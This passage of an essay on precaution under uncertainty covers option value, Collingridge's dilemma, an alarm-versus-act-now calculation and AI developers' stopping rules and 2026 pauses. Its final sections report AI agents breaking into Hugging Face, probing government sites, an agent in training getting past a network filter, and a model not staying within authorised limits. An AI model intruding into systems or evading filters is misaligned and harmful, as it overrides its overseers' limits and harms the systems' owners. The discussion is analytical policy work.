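E is the average over what the owner might learn. The owner chooses after learning in the first term and before learning in the second. Here the option value is 230 − 190 = 40. It can never be negative, because an owner who has learned more can still make the choice they would have made before learning. Fisher stresses that the option value depends on learning, so postponing the decision gains nothing if the next period brings no new information.

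### Waiting while a technology spreads

Waiting to clear a forest keeps it standing, but people usually go on using a new technology while they wait to see its effects. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and other technologies depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

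*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies a similar argument to AI. It compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as the evidence improves. This applies more to interventions that stop something from spreading than to repairs, which often work better once engineers understand the fault.

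Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay a precaution. A government that builds a flood barrier cannot recover the money if the sea rises less than expected, so it may gain by learning more first. The OECD points out that climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility, since money spent on cutting emissions can be impossible to recover and climate damage caused by waiting can be impossible to reverse. Both waiting and acting early therefore have option value, and which has more depends on the sizes of the two losses and how quickly people learn.

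Some precautions have side effects that last even if governments withdraw them. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability (cited in Gans 2024). Researchers who leave a field may not come back when the law becomes clearer. A short pause in training an AI model is much easier to reverse, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint.

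Going slowly is an option between stopping and carrying on as before. *Regulating transformative technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's dangers while adopting it. In the model, the best course was to adopt slowly at first and usually to speed up later. If the possible damage was large and grew with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress was a reason for slower adoption.

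### Acting now or waiting for an alarm

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose acting now costs C and removes the danger. The alternative is to carry on and act only if an alarm goes off. The expected cost of waiting is

p[sC + (1 − s)L] + (1 − p)fC

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- s is the share of real dangers for which the alarm comes in time.
- f is the probability of a false alarm when there is no danger.
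- L is the loss if the danger is real and no alarm comes in time.

This example uses p = 0.05 and C = 1, with s = 0.55 and f = 0.25 taken from the robot failure predictor at its middle setting. Acting now has a loss of 1. If L = 100, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.55 + 45) + 0.95 × 0.25, or about 2.5, so acting now is better. If L = 20, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.7, so waiting is better. The two choices are equal when L is about 33 times C. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI development.

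The best alarm setting also depends on the loss. The table shows the same calculation with the rates measured at the predictor's other settings.

| Alarm | In time (s) | False (f) | Cost of waiting if L = 20 | Cost of waiting if L = 100 | Act now if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | 88% | 64% | 0.77 | 1.3 | 58 |
| middle | 55% | 25% | 0.72 | 2.5 | 33 |
| strict | 33% | 14% | 0.82 | 3.5 | 25 |

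For the smaller loss, the alarm settings perform almost equally well. For the larger loss, the sensitive alarm is by far the best setting despite its false alarms, but acting immediately is even better.

The formula assumes that acting after an alarm costs no more than acting now, but in Collingridge's dilemma it usually costs more. With L = 20 and the middle setting, waiting is no longer the better choice once acting late costs more than about twice as much as acting early.

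### The case against acting on weak evidence

The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of p, which is often little more than a guess for an event that has never happened. With the middle alarm, acting now is better if p is above 1.7 per cent when L = 100, or above 8 per cent when L = 20. Well-informed people's estimates of p could easily differ by more than the gap between those two thresholds.

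A very large L makes the problem worse. If L = 1,000, a probability of 0.17 per cent is enough to justify acting now, and nobody can tell that probability from one ten times smaller. Anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could then justify almost any precaution. Governments and companies face many such claims at once and can't pay for a precaution against each. They may also need to keep working with a technology to find out whether the danger exists.

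As with the lakes and the robots, most alarms about a rare danger would be false, and people who stopped for every one might soon start ignoring them.

These are good reasons to demand strong evidence for precautions that are expensive or permanent, but weaker reasons to demand it for cheap, temporary ones. OpenAI's staff had an uncertain alert in June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and pausing one test while they investigated would probably have caused little disruption. Weak evidence can justify a pause if somebody decides beforehand what result would end it and uses the time to collect better evidence.

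### Stopping rules at AI companies

AI developers have tried to write down in advance when they will intervene. Their safety policies list dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks, and require stronger safeguards for models that reach them. A sensible threshold is set below the dangerous level, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and its abilities grow between tests. For example, a company that tests a model each time its training compute doubles needs to set the threshold at least one doubling below the dangerous level.

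A company can add a margin by acting unless it can rule the danger out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated that model as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" level. This precaution came 25 days before the company confirmed that level on 1 September. But the company measures the margin from its own estimate of where danger begins, and if that estimate is too high, even a generous margin may be too small.

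Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in a new version of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The threshold experiments illustrate the reason for this change. A player who buys chips alone pays for them and still suffers the loss if the group falls short. A careful developer who stops alone may likewise give up influence without preventing the danger. But the rule stops working when competition is closest. If every developer adopted it, at most one could have a significant lead over all the others, so at most one would have to pause.

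Both companies nevertheless paused some work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and the Press Trust of India report, all from 2026.

| Announced | What stopped | Trigger | How long | Has it ended? |
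|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities | not established | not established, but Astra's release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 18 August | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | followed the Hugging Face intrusion | two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | yes |
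| Anthropic, 31 August | outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | not established, but followed intrusions by its models | several weeks | not established |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September | until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards | no restart reported by 7 October |

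*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links the last pause to a different trigger, incidents during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

The full extent of the harm to the companies from pausing is not established. The known harm is lost time, which matters to a company whose rivals continue to train. Both companies accepted this without an agreement that others would also pause, so competition did not rule out every unilateral pause. But these pauses were short or partial, or have not yet lasted long, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year.

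Only the pause of 7 August clearly began with a capability threshold. The September pause followed an agent's escape from its restrictions, and the other two followed intrusions into real systems. Waiting for an incident before pausing provides firmer evidence, but it works only if people can recover from the first serious incident.
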